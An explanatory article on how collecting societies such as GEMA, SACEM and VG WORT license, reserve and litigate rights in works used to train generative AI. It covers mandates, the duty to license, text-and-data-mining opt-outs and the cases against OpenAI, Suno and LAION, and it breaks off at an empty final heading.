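# Collecting societies and the training of generative AI models

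## What is a collecting society, and where does AI training touch copyright?

A collecting society, which lawyers also call a collective management organisation, licenses and enforces copyright for many rights holders at once and pays them the proceeds. Under the *General Provisions* of the EU's 2014 directive on the subject, its sole or main purpose must be to manage rights for more than one rights holder, for their collective benefit. Its members must also own or control it, or it must operate on a not-for-profit basis. The worldwide federation of authors' societies, the International Confederation of Societies of Authors and Composers (CISAC), had 228 members in 111 countries in May 2026, according to IMRO's *CISAC 2026 Annual Report Published* (2026). *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026) reported that societies collected about €15.5 billion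 for authors in 2025, 11.3% more than in 2024. About half of the growth came from one American body whose figures CISAC counted for the first time.

Generative AI models produce text, images or music, and their developers train them on copies of enormous numbers of works. Many of those works belong to members of collecting societies.

### Why authors pool their rights

Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to allow or forbid certain uses of a work. A novelist can exercise most of that right alone, through a contract with one publisher, but a songwriter cannot do so when strangers perform the song in cafés across the country.

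WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), a handbook from the UN agency for intellectual property, traces the modern music society to a dispute over a restaurant bill. In 1847 the composers Paul Henrion and Victor Parizot and the writer Ernest Bourget ate at Ambassadeurs, a Paris restaurant whose orchestra played their works. They refused to pay for their meal unless they were paid for their music. They won the lawsuit that followed, but restaurants in Marseille, Lyon and Lille were presumably playing the same songs, and the three men could not monitor them all. In 1850 French authors founded a body to do it for them, and SACEM, still France's music society, soon replaced it.

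Collecting societies now work on a scale that no individual could manage. GEMA, the German society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, dealt with 870,000 events in 2025. Users benefit too, since a broadcaster would otherwise have to find and negotiate with every songwriter whose work it plays. Societies also give authors more bargaining power. CISAC's *The Importance of Collective Management* (2020) points out that a single author, unlike a film company, mostly can't protect their own interests in a negotiation.

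A collecting society that pools the rights of nearly everyone in its field is close to a monopoly, so many countries regulate these societies. In Germany, the patent office supervises them and runs an arbitration board for disputes over their prices.

### One song, from mandate to payment

Suppose a composer and a lyricist in Germany write a song together and join GEMA. Each signs a mandate, the contract that gives the society power over certain rights for certain uses. GEMA's *Deed of Assignment* transfers worldwide rights to the society as trustee, including the rights to perform, broadcast and record the music and to put it online. Even if the composer later gives a concert of only their own songs, the organiser needs a GEMA licence, and the composer receives the licence fee minus administration costs. The deed refers to "all current and future types of use", but whether a society's mandates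 cover AI training is a separate question.

GEMA then sells blanket licences, which cover every work it represents. It sets the price in a tariff, its published terms for a type of use. *Gaststätten, Hotels, Pensionen* (2026), GEMA's tariff for restaurants and hotels, charges €29.51 a month for recorded background music in a room of up to 100 square metres. The fee doesn't depend on which songs the owner plays or how many.

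A radio station pays a share of its broadcasting income instead. GEMA's *Tarif Radio* (2023) sets the share at 7.5% for ordinary broadcasting if the programme consists entirely of music. It falls in proportion as the station adds talk. GEMA's *Radio Royalty Rates Schedule* (2018), an earlier version of the tariff, gives the formula and works it through for a station with 78% music:

7.5 ÷ 100 × 78 = 5.85%

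On broadcasting income of €1 million, that station would owe €58,500 plus tax.

Now GEMA has to find out whose music the station played. Stations report most of this, and software that recognises recordings identifies some of the rest, according to GEMA (2025). The society also deducts its costs. In 2025 it earned €1.34 billion, deducted 14.1% of that, and had €1.15 billion to distribute.

The rest goes to the people behind each work. According to GEMA's *How are collections from rights management distributed?*, the composer gets 64% of the money from performances and broadcasts and the lyricist gets 36%, unless they agree on a different split. A publisher takes a third of the share of any writer it has under contract, so a lyricist with a publisher keeps 24% and the publisher gets 12%. For recordings, the composer and lyricist get equal shares, and a publisher takes 40% of its writer's share.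 GEMA's members set these rules at their general assembly. According to a summary from the European Parliament, EU law requires the society to pay within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, unless objective reasons prevent it.

The song may also be used abroad, so national societies sign representation agreements with each other. Campus Darstellende Künste's *Collecting societies* explains for people in the performing arts that these agreements work in both directions. If a Swedish station plays the song, the Swedish society licenses the station and passes the money to GEMA. A German theatre can likewise license a Swedish composer's work through GEMA. According to GEMA's *This is our setup*, GEMA represents almost two million creators through such agreements.

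So one licence from one society comes close to covering the world's music, at least for cafés and radio. For online use, an AI developer who wanted everything would have to deal with several sellers, because some large publishers have taken the online recording rights in their Anglo-American catalogues out of the general pool and license them through separate companies. GEMA lists two of these companies among its own subsidiaries.

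### Music, recordings and text

A song on a streaming service is covered by two sets of rights, one in the composition and lyrics and the other in the recording. Societies such as GEMA and SACEM deal only with the composition and lyrics, as do PRS for Music in the UK, STIM in Sweden, Koda in Denmark, SUISA in Switzerland, JASRAC in Japan, SOCAN in Canada, and ASCAP and BMI in the US.

Performers and record producers have their own collecting societies. In Germany, GVL collects for the people who perform works on stage and on record (GVL, 2021). PPL in the UK and SoundExchange in the US do similar work. Much of these societies' income comes from uses that rightholders must be paid for but cannot refuse. GVL's *Use music in public* describes one example, the fee for playing recordings in bars, shops and hairdressers' salons, which GEMA collects on GVL's behalf. Record companies generally keep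 the right to license copies of their recordings. When one makes a deal with an AI developer, it licenses only its own catalogue, which WIPO does not count as collective management.

Text societies came later and for a different reason. Writers have always dealt directly with publishers, but the photocopier let offices and universities copy articles in quantities no publisher could track. WIPO's *Collective Management of Text and Image-Based Works* (2023) begins its history with a 1955 German ruling that an industrial company could not copy articles from scientific journals for its staff without permission. That decision led to VG WORT, the German society for authors and publishers of text. Sweden's BONUS Copyright Access, founded in 1973, was the first to specialise in photocopying. By early 2023 such bodies existed in around 85 countries. The main ones include the Copyright Licensing Agency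 in the UK, the Copyright Clearance Center in the US, the Centre Français d'exploitation du droit de Copie in France, Copydan Writing in Denmark and the Copyright Agency in Australia.

This history limits what text societies can sell. A music society usually controls the main ways in which a song earns money, while a text society controls secondary uses that were too small or scattered for publishers to handle. The Copyright Clearance Center, for instance, works only with non-exclusive mandates. Rights holders choose which programmes to join and which works to include, and they can still make their own deals.

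### Where a model may copy a work

The term "AI training" covers at least four points at which someone may copy a protected work, and copyright law can treat each one differently.

The first step is to collect the data, which means downloading and storing web pages, books or songs. Often someone other than the developer does this. Common Crawl, for example, copies large parts of the web and lets others use the copies. LAION, a German group, published a dataset that contained only links to images, so a developer who wanted to train on it had to download each image again and needed a legal basis for doing so.

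During training, software loads those copies into memory, usually in small pieces, and adjusts the model's numerical parameters so that it predicts the material better. Each load makes a temporary copy. EU law generally counts even brief technical copies as reproduction, though some copyright scholars still contest that choice.

Copyright may also apply to the stored model, which is a large file of parameters. Developers say that this file holds statistical patterns and no works, but models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. Memorisation means that a model stores a work in such a way that it can reproduce it recognisably. A Munich court treated this as copying in November 2025, in a case that GEMA brought against OpenAI. Copyright law is territorial, and most models are trained outside Europe. But if the model itself contains a copy, European law may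 apply wherever in Europe someone stores or distributes it, as SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* points out.

The last stage is the output. When a chatbot answers a request with the full lyrics of a song, it makes a new copy and may also communicate the work to the public. Output is easier for a collecting society to examine than the earlier stages, because anyone with an account can see it, while the earlier stages happen on the developer's own machines.

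### The EU exception and US fair use

The EU's copyright directive of 2019 allows copying for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as any automated technique that analyses digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns or trends. Article 3 covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, and rights holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4, on which commercial developers rely, covers any purpose and requires no payment. It applies only if the developer has lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out by reserving the right. If there is a valid opt-out, the developer needs a licence. The directive predates ChatGPT, and people have disputed whether Article 4 applies to generative AI at all. The European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025), an opinion from a group of independent scholars,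 concludes that it does, but that it covers only some of the copying up to and including training, and not the sale of the trained model or the output. The opinion also warns that developers could escape opt-outs by building on datasets that others made under the research exception. The EU's AI Act of 2024 supports the view that Article 4 applies to generative AI, since it obliges providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. It also requires them to publish a summary of their training content.

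The US has no specific copyright exception for data mining, so developers rely on fair use, a general defence to copyright infringement in section 107 of the US Copyright Act. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; the amount and importance of the part used; and the effect of the use on the work's market or value. On the first factor, judges look closely at whether the use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original. No single factor is decisive, and the court rules after the copying has happened. If the defence succeeds, the developer owes nothing, even if the author has reserved their rights. Collecting societies can still affect the result, because a working licence market is evidence of lost income. In 1994, in *American Geophysical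 Union v. Texaco*, a federal appeals court held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use, partly because the Copyright Clearance Center offered licences for it.

### Two ways for the law to help a society

A society that relies on mandates can license only its own members' works and those of its partner societies. This leaves gaps when a use involves nearly everything ever published. Legislators have two established ways to fill them.

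An extended collective licence is an agreement that a collecting society and a user negotiate freely, and that the law then extends to authors who never joined the society, unless they opt out. The society must already represent a substantial number of the rights holders concerned and must pay non-members on the same terms as members. The Nordic countries introduced the model for music on the radio in the 1960s and extended it to photocopying in the 1970s. The 2019 directive permits all EU states to adopt something similar, with safeguards.

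A statutory remuneration right is a right to be paid for a use that the author cannot forbid, or no longer controls. A society usually collects the money. Germany has had such a right since 1965 for private copying: manufacturers and importers of recording equipment pay a levy, which societies share out among rights holders. Japan has one for schools, which since 2021 have paid a single body for sending copyrighted material to pupils online. Putting such a right into law does not guarantee income. A 2020 CISAC study, cited by WIPO, found that at least 74 countries had private copying payments in their laws, but only 38 had effectively put them into practice.

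### What a society can do now

No new law is necessary for the three means that societies already use. They can reserve rights, sell licences and sue.

A collecting society may opt out its whole repertoire if its mandates give it that power. The European Copyright Society noted that a growing number of these opt-outs resembled press releases, and asked the EU to clarify who may opt out, when, and in what form. An opt-out brings in no money by itself, but it gives a licence value because developers can no longer use the repertoire for free in Europe.

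Some collecting societies also sell AI licences. According to JASRAC's list of foreign societies' AI activities, *海外の著作権管理団体等の生成AIに関する取り組み*, STIM made the world's first AI licence agreement for music in September 2025. GEMA published a licensing model a year earlier, and in July 2026 it announced a dataset of music for training, with the rights in both compositions and recordings cleared.

GEMA has also been the most active in court. It sued OpenAI in November 2024 and the music generator Suno in January 2025, and won both cases at first instance. Koda sued Suno in November 2025 and SOCAN followed in September 2026. GEMA sees its lawsuits and licences as connected. Its chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, described the judgment against OpenAI as part of building "the foundations of a sustainable licensing market".

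## Which AI rights do the societies hold, and may they refuse a licence?

A society's power to reserve rights, sell licences and sue depends on its mandate, which sets out the rights its members have entrusted to it. A user can challenge a society that goes beyond its mandate. Mandates written before ChatGPT rarely mention generative AI, so several societies have had to ask their members for broader ones.

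### How GEMA obtained its AI rights

GEMA's deed covers future types of use, but under section 31(5) of the German Copyright Act, if a contract doesn't name a type of use individually, the grant goes only as far as the contract's purpose requires. A developer can therefore argue that a songwriter who joined in 1995 gave GEMA rights for radio and records, but none for language models.

GEMA first changed the contract in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. GEMA's *Tagesordnung für die Versammlung der ordentlichen Mitglieder* (2022), the agenda for that year's members' meeting, proposed adding one sentence to the clause on recording and reproduction rights, to let GEMA declare opt-outs from text and data mining. The supervisory and management boards explained that opt-outs could become a basis for paid licences, but only if someone bundled a large repertoire. They called the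 change an attempt to open up new licensing opportunities and promised to watch how it worked in practice.

In 2022 GEMA gained an express power to object to AI training, but no express right to license it. The same clause excludes "graphic rights", meaning rights in the written notes or words, unless the contract provides otherwise. Since 2020 members have been able to give GEMA the graphic rights in their lyrics for interactive online uses. A chatbot displays lyrics as text, so a lawsuit about chatbots needed a firmer legal basis than a clause written mainly for recordings.

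GEMA therefore made special agreements in late 2024 with the lyricists and publishers of the nine songs in its case against OpenAI. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the Munich regional court's judgment in that case, quotes the main clause. That clause gives GEMA the exclusive right to use the lyrics in AI models and systems, particularly for training and fine-tuning, as context that a system processes, and in output. It expressly covers chatbots and AI search engines. The lyricists also authorised GEMA to sue over distorted versions of their lyrics, and assigned it their claims to information and damages.

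OpenAI challenged these contracts, arguing that GEMA had shown no unbroken chain of rights, that its standard mandates were too opaque to be valid, and that the lyricists had signed a blank authorisation without being able to tell how much it covered. The court disagreed. The parties had made the agreements specifically for this dispute, so the lyricists could tell what they were authorising, and each had signed by hand. The court also noted that neither side claimed the publishers already held exclusive AI rights in the lyrics. Because the court could rely on the 2024 agreements, its ruling is weak evidence that GEMA's ordinary mandate would have been enough.

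The Suno case took even more paperwork. According to a timeline by the trade news site PPC Land, composers and publishers signed supplementary AI agreements between September 2024 and October 2025. GEMA filed the lawsuit in January 2025 and expanded its claims in October. Co-authors authorised GEMA to seek an injunction on their behalf between 24 February and 2 March 2026, one week before the hearing. The case concerned six works, and for one, "Mambo No. 5", GEMA asserted only an arranger's rights in the chorus.

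GEMA can collect signatures for six songs, but hardly for its whole repertoire. To license the whole repertoire, it needs a general mandate that will survive a challenge like OpenAI's. In 2025 the members' meeting adopted a new version of the mandate contract, which GEMA's *virtuos 1/2025* (2025) described as an editorial redraft.

### Why ASCAP and BMI are in a weaker position

ASCAP and BMI represent American songwriters and publishers, but their main right is public performance, which covers radio, concerts, streaming and music in bars. Training a model involves copying, and in the US publishers generally control the right to copy a composition.

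ASCAP and BMI have operated since 1941 under consent decrees, which are antitrust settlements with the US Justice Department that a federal court enforces. ASCAP's decree, last rewritten in 2001, forbids it to hold or license any right in musical works other than public performance, so its members can't give it a wider mandate. It may hold even that right only non-exclusively, which leaves members free to make their own deals. BMI's decree has no equally explicit ban, but BMI has also built its business on performance rights.

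The rights a society holds also affect whether it can sue in its own name. US law lets only the owner of an exclusive right sue for infringing it, so ASCAP brings its performance cases in its members' names. GEMA had exclusive AI rights in the nine lyrics, so it could sue OpenAI in its own name. ASCAP also can't pass training rights to a European partner if it doesn't have them, so a European licence can include those rights in American songs only if they come from the publishers or by some other route.

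For performances, the decrees leave ASCAP and BMI almost no power to refuse. A service that asks ASCAP for a licence in writing may start performing the music while the two sides negotiate. If they can't agree, a federal court in New York sets a reasonable fee. Some large publishers tried to avoid this system in the early 2010s by withdrawing their digital rights from ASCAP while leaving their other performance rights in it. The internet radio service Pandora objected, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that ASCAP had to license Pandora for every work in its repertoire, so publishers could not let ASCAP license their songs to bars and radio stations but exclude one kind of user. An AI service that streamed recognisable versions of members' songs could probably demand a performance licence on the same basis, although the licence would not make the underlying copying legal.

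### How text societies asked their members

VG WORT chose a much narrower mandate than GEMA. On 1 June 2024, its members' meeting approved a new clause that lets it license companies, other commercial bodies and public authorities to use works in AI systems for internal purposes (VG WORT, 2024). Licensees must have acquired the works legally. They may convert and index them, use them to develop or train a system, and share the output with their own staff. The only external use allowed is sending output to public bodies in registration and approval procedures.

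The explanation expressly excludes licences for software companies that provide AI services to others, leaving that decision to authors and publishers. VG WORT can therefore license a pharmaceutical company to let its staff search journal articles with AI, but under this clause it can't license OpenAI to train ChatGPT. In a later update on AI, the society's managing director, Robert Staats, wrote that collective AI licences for text were often for use inside companies. VG WORT was then preparing its own with the Copyright Clearance Center. It has since added internal AI use to its company licence, according to WindPress' *AI Re-Use Rights for Content Now Available in Digital Copyright License*.

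VG WORT treated members as having consented unless they objected within six weeks. It sent the last notices on 14 October 2024 and accepted objections until 29 November. This method lets a society with a huge membership update its contracts, but it shows little about what authors want, because some of those who did not object will have agreed, while others may not have read the letter.

An author who stayed silent also waived possible copyright claims against VG WORT's licensees for internal use of an AI system that another company had trained on the author's work without permission. The waiver protects the licensee but, as worded, not the developer. Licensees may also keep using systems they built during the licence after it ends, so an author who leaves later can't get the work removed from those systems.

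The mandate is not exclusive in practice, because authors and publishers can still license the same uses themselves or through someone else. They can also end only this part of the contract, with six months' notice to the end of a calendar year. By contrast, the lyricists in the OpenAI case gave GEMA an exclusive right, so they can't sell a competing AI licence for those lyrics.

VG Bild-Kunst, the German society for visual artists, photographers and film-makers, put the choice to its members more directly. Its motion for the meeting of 13 July 2024, *Antrag 13 Rechteeinräumung zum Training großer Sprachmodelle (KI)* (2024), asked whether members should exercise their AI rights individually or collectively. It noted that publishers, agencies and producers were exploring AI while trying to keep control of their portfolios. Members who did not want a collective licence could refuse the change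 or take the rights back later.

A separate motion, for people who work in film, combined the power to opt out with the right to license, whereas GEMA's 2022 amendment had mentioned only the opt-out. VG Bild-Kunst (2024) reasoned that only a collective body could sensibly grant such a licence. It also answered the likely objection that film-makers have already given their rights to producers, arguing that those contracts cover only uses of a film as a film and that training an AI system isn't one.

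In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency gets authors' rights through the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society and publishers' rights through Publishers' Licensing Services. In April 2025 the three bodies announced that they were developing a licence for training generative AI. The agency has to satisfy both authors and publishers, who may want different things from such a licence. Unlike most individual authors, a publisher with a large catalogue can negotiate with a developer by itself, and it might prefer to keep its best material out of a collective scheme.

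EU law gives some protection to an author who wants no AI licence. Article 5 of the 2014 directive on collective management lets rights holders choose which rights or categories of rights to entrust to a society, and withdraw them with no more than six months' notice. This is more useful when the society divides its categories finely. VG WORT has a separate AI clause, so an author can withdraw from it without affecting other rights. GEMA put its opt-out power in the clause that also covers recordings, which few songwriters could afford to withdraw. An author who keeps the AI rights has to declare opt-outs, find infringements and pay for lawsuits without the society's help.

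### Can a society say no?

Under section 34 of the Collecting Societies Act, a German society must normally license the rights it holds to anyone who asks, on reasonable terms. The terms must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must provide for adequate payment. This duty to license exists because a café or broadcaster that GEMA turned away could not get a licence elsewhere.

EU law is less strict than German law. Under Article 16 of the 2014 directive, societies and users must negotiate in good faith, and tariffs must be reasonable in relation to the economic value of the use. But once a society has the information it needs, it may either offer a licence or give the user its reasons for not licensing the service. A society in another EU country may therefore have more freedom to refuse an AI developer than GEMA does, unless national law adds a duty like Germany's.

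Even in Germany, the duty to license has an exception. In *Seeing is Believing* (2009), the Federal Court of Justice recognised that a society may refuse a licence if refusing would not abuse its monopoly and its legitimate interests outweigh the user's. The exception depends on the individual case, so GEMA could hardly use it to refuse all AI developers because its members dislike the technology.

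Societies have more freedom to set conditions than to refuse a licence. VG Bild-Kunst told the German Digital Library that it would license small preview images only if the library took technical measures to stop other websites from embedding them. The library objected, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2021 the court held that embedding an image by circumventing such measures requires the copyright holder's permission, which supported the society's reason for the condition. A music society might similarly require an AI developer to filter out near-copies of songs or keep records of its training data. It would have to show that the condition was reasonable and apply it to every comparable developer.

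### What happens when the parties disagree about the price

German law prevents a society from effectively refusing a licence by setting a high price. If a user disputes the fee, section 37 of the Collecting Societies Act treats the licence as granted once the user has paid the part it accepts and either paid the rest under reserve or deposited it.

Suppose GEMA asks a developer for €10 million a year and the developer thinks €2 million is fair. The developer pays €2 million outright and pays or deposits the other €8 million under reserve. It can then use the music legally while the dispute continues. If the reasonable fee turns out to be €5 million, the developer gets €5 million back.

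This removes the society's veto, but the user must first provide the full amount, which is a serious burden for a start-up, though less so for a company the size of OpenAI. Section 37 also covers only disagreements about the amount, not cases where the developer accepts the price but rejects a demand for filters or records.

The patent office's arbitration board normally examines disputes over a tariff before they go to court. Under section 39 of the Act, a tariff should usually be based on the financial benefit the user gains from the works. In the UK, the Copyright Tribunal can review the terms of licensing schemes and hear complaints about unreasonable refusals.

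EU competition law also limits the societies, because it prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position and most societies are dominant in their own country. In *BRT v SABAM* (1974), the EU's Court of Justice held that a society may be abusing its position if it makes its members hand over more rights than it needs to do its job. A society that forced songwriters to include AI training in an all-or-nothing mandate would risk a complaint on this ground.

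Others protect users. In *Kanal 5 v STIM* (2008), two Swedish television channels challenged a fee based on their revenue. The court allowed such fees in principle if they were broadly proportionate to the amount of music broadcast, unless a more precise method was available that would not raise costs disproportionately. In a 2017 case about the Latvian society AKKA/LAA, the court held that rates appreciably higher than those in comparable member states may indicate abuse, and that the society must then justify the difference.

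These rules suit broadcasters better than AI companies. A radio station can count its minutes of music, but a general-purpose AI company earns money from programming, search and office work, and there is no agreed way to measure how much of that income comes from songs. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that GEMA wants fees for training, for output and for what users later do with the output. Developers could reply that this charges them several times for the same music. A court would also have few established AI tariffs in other countries to compare.

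### Does the duty cover AI training and past infringers?

Section 34 applies to the rights a society manages, regardless of technology, so if GEMA holds the right to license AI training, an AI developer can presumably demand a licence just as a café can. VG WORT's 2024 clause gives it no right to license outside AI providers, so OpenAI can't force it to grant a licence. In practice, members decide whether AI developers can be refused when they write the society's mandate. Lyricists who transfer AI rights to GEMA gain a powerful organisation to pursue their claims, but they give up much of their ability to refuse.

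OpenAI argued before LG München I that a society with a duty to license has no genuine interest in a ban, and that GEMA was abusing the lawsuit to impose an unlawful licensing model. GEMA replied that it was carrying out its legal task of protecting members' rights collectively and did not intend to push through any particular licensing model.

The court rejected the abuse defence and granted the injunction. It also refused OpenAI a grace period, although the company warned that it might have to withdraw its service from Germany. Section 100 of the Copyright Act allows some infringers to pay compensation instead of stopping, but only if they were not at fault. OpenAI did not qualify because the court found it at least negligent.

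The outcome fits the wording of the Collecting Societies Act. The duty to license applies to a user who asks for a licence, and section 37 applies to one who has paid or deposited the money. Neither provision licenses a developer who has taken neither step, and neither cancels liability for earlier copying. A society that can't refuse a future licence can therefore still get an injunction against unlicensed use and claim damages for past copying.

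It is less clear whether a society could make a new licence conditional on settling old claims. GEMA could argue that it has a legitimate interest in not rewarding companies that used its members' music before negotiating. A developer could answer that the claims belong in a separate lawsuit, and that tying them to the licence would exploit a monopoly. The question may matter less because German courts can calculate damages from the licence fee the infringer should have paid. The same tariff dispute would then also decide much of what the developer owes for past use. OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, and the Suno judgment can also be appealed.

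## Can a society's opt-out keep works out of training data?

An opt-out has legal effect, but it does not block downloads. It changes what goes into a dataset only if the developer's software finds it, interprets it and matches it to the right works. This is hard for societies to arrange because the songs and books they represent are mostly on websites that other people run.

### What the law asks for

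Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive requires rights holders to reserve their rights expressly and, for content publicly available online, "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" (quoted in Complete Music Update, 2023). The words "such as" suggest that other methods may also count. But section 44b(3) of the German Copyright Act, reprinted in GEMA's *Declaration of Rights Reservation* (2023), makes a reservation for online works effective only if it is machine-readable.

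Neither text defines "machine-readable". Under Recital 18 of the directive, rights holders can put a reservation in a website's terms and conditions, although companies normally write those for people. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the prevailing view among lawyers was still that ordinary prose is not machine-readable and that rights holders should use technical signals instead.

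Courts have disagreed as well. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) compares an Amsterdam ruling from late 2024 with a Danish one from October 2025, neither of which concerned AI training. The Dutch court required a reservation that automated systems could detect and process in practice. The Danish court accepted a ban on scraping in the data policy on a company's website.

### Websites, files and whole repertoires

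The most common technical signal is robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) and the parts of the site they may not visit. It is easy to set up, and crawler operators already know how to read it. But only the site's operator can edit it, and it applies to addresses on the site, so it can't separate one song from another on the same page. The basic version also can't allow a crawler to use a page for one purpose, such as search, while forbidding another, such as AI training. In September 2025 the web infrastructure company Cloudflare published an extension with separate settings for AI training, AI input and search.

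A rights holder can instead attach the reservation to the file. C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a file came from, can carry a statement about data mining. The statement is meant to travel with the file, but web platforms routinely strip such metadata when they compress files, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a post on a technology industry blog. A digital signature also proves only who signed a file, and the signer may not own the copyright.

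A single declaration by a society covers its whole repertoire. The society doesn't need access to any website or file, and its members don't need to know what robots.txt is. But the declaration isn't attached to anything a crawler fetches, unless the crawler visits the society's own website.

### The SACEM and GEMA reservations

SACEM declared its opt-out on 12 October 2023, under the French version of Article 4. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *AI data mining* pointed out that SACEM wanted developers to ask for authorisation and negotiate the terms, and did not intend to refuse AI uses. It was using the opt-out to regain an exclusive right that it could then license. The Dutch music society BumaStemra took the same approach and said it did not aim to hold back AI.

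It is less certain whether SACEM had the power to do this. Its members grant it exclusive performance and reproduction rights in all their current and future works, and SACEM treated the right to opt out as part of that grant. In a guide to AI, SACEM (2025) still based the declaration on the rights it already held. The Kluwer Copyright Blog post called this reading "far from obvious" and suggested that SACEM might need specific authorisation from its members before licensing AI uses. Otherwise, a licence negotiated by SACEM could bind a composer who wanted no AI training at all.

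According to GEMA's *Text and data mining*, the society published its reservation as soon as the German provision came into force, in June 2021. Its members did not give it an express power to opt out until May 2022, so a developer could dispute whether the reservation was valid before then.

The version GEMA published in December 2023 is a two-page PDF in ordinary prose. It expressly mentions text and data mining, and it extends to uses outside Germany as far as foreign law allows. In it, GEMA also reminds licensees that broadcasters and online services that make its repertoire available to the public must declare the reservation themselves, in machine-readable form. This duty may matter more than the declaration itself. GEMA is in effect using its licence contracts to get its opt-out onto websites it doesn't control.

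ADAGP, the French society for visual artists, added a machine-readable XML summary to its general statement, according to CISAC's *ADAGP opposes the use of works from its repertoire by AI systems*. A crawler would still have to find the summary and identify which pictures it covers.

### How a crawler misses the declaration

GEMA's terms require licensed lyrics websites to include a machine-readable opt-out, which tells crawlers that the lyrics may not be used and which a compliant developer will respect. If a website's operator forgets to include it, GEMA can complain to the operator, but the developer will argue that the site had no machine-readable opt-out.

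Suppose a fan has copied the same lyrics onto a personal blog. The fan has no contract with GEMA and has probably never thought about crawlers, so the crawler finds an open page with no reservation. Even a developer who had read GEMA's PDF would need software that could recognise the lyrics and look up who represents their writers, because the PDF doesn't name any songs. This is harder when a song has two lyricists in different societies. Books have the same problem once extracts and copies appear outside the publisher's own site.

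Opt-outs can also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months before SACEM made its declaration. An opt-out also doesn't bind researchers who build a dataset under Article 3. The Society of Audiovisual Authors' *Danish Presidency* (2025), a submission from the umbrella body for societies of screenwriters and directors, argues that Article 4 applies once a commercial developer acquires a research dataset. The developer would then have to remove or license any works whose owners have opted out or had no chance to do so.

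### Kneschke v LAION

In the leading German case on machine readability, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copyright infringement. He had placed a photograph with an agency whose website prohibited automated programs from activities such as scraping and indexing. In 2021, while building the LAION-5B dataset, LAION downloaded the photograph to check with software whether it matched its description.

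The Hamburg regional court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 because it found LAION could rely on the research exception. It didn't have to decide whether the agency's terms were machine-readable, but it suggested they might be, since language models can process ordinary text. According to Bird & Bird's *Long awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg*, the court thought it inconsistent to let developers use the exception to build ever more powerful models without expecting them to use AI to detect opt-outs.

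The appeal court upheld the result on 10 December 2025 but took a stricter view of the reservation. It held that LAION could rely on the general exception as well as the research exception, because the agency's opt-out was invalid. A machine must be able to interpret a reservation well enough to exclude the content automatically, and the court judged this by the technology available in 2021. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the agency's terms did not expressly mention text and data mining, so software would have had to infer that they covered it. According to Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*, a reservation doesn't have to use those words if its meaning is clear, but Kneschke had not shown that machines could interpret such terms at the time.

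The appeal ruling helps societies in one respect. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* reports that the court accepted that the agency's opt-out could in principle benefit the photographer. By the same reasoning, a streaming service's opt-out signal could protect a GEMA songwriter. The court's focus on 2021 also limits the ruling's damage to opt-outs in ordinary language. A society suing over a crawl in 2025 could show that cheap language models were able to read its declaration, and GEMA's declaration explicitly mentions text and data mining.

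But the agency's terms were on the same website as the photograph, and the case was about whether a machine could interpret them. A society's declaration is usually on a different website from the work, and better language models don't solve that problem. The case is now before the Federal Court of Justice.

### What the Munich cases add

OpenAI told the Munich court that it could use the nine GEMA lyrics because they came from datasets whose compilers had followed robots.txt. The court did not need to rule on this because it had found that the models memorised the lyrics, and in its view the exception doesn't cover memorisation, with or without an opt-out. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads several passages, none of them binding, as hints that the court would have accepted opt-outs made by means other than formal standards such as robots.txt.

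GEMA therefore won without having to prove that its reservation was valid. That helps with songs a model can reproduce, but the same court held that training without memorisation can fall under the exception. For the many works that leave no recognisable trace in a model, a valid opt-out may be a society's only basis for demanding payment for training. In the Suno case, the opt-out may not matter, because the exception also requires lawful access. A developer that obtained recordings by stream-ripping (saving streams as files) may lose the exception even if nobody opted out. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, has since examined for the EU's Court of Justice how far the exception covers training.

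### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives opt-outs some support from a regulator. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) has required providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Commission's AI Office supervises this duty and has had enforcement powers since August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). The Office can examine a provider's policy as a whole, whereas a society that goes to court has to show that the developer copied particular works.

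A voluntary Code of Practice, finalised in 2025, turns the duty into more specific commitments. Companies that sign its copyright chapter promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other appropriate machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted or that stakeholders have agreed on in a process run by the Commission. A PDF on a society's website is neither robots.txt nor such a protocol, so a developer could keep every specific promise about crawling and still copy works that GEMA or SACEM has reserved. The Code doesn't settle whether that copying is legal, because the Court of Justice has final authority over what Article 4(3) requires.

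The Commission has been trying to agree a list of further protocols, which it plans to review at least every two years. It asked about seven candidates in a consultation that began in late 2025. Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a response from the German digital industry association, criticises all seven. It puts reported use of TDMRep, a protocol for reserving data mining rights on websites, below 3%, and counts fewer than 50 images signed with a C2PA reservation. Bitkom's members have an interest in fewer obligations, but low use is a problem for a system that depends on everyone recognising the same signals.

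According to the Disruptive Competition Project, a workshop on 2 June 2026 ended in disagreement and the Commission delayed the second one. The Project also complained that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations. In October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the main problems with opt-outs. Robots.txt is so far the only protocol that the Code's signatories have promised by name to follow.

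### Would a registry solve the problem?

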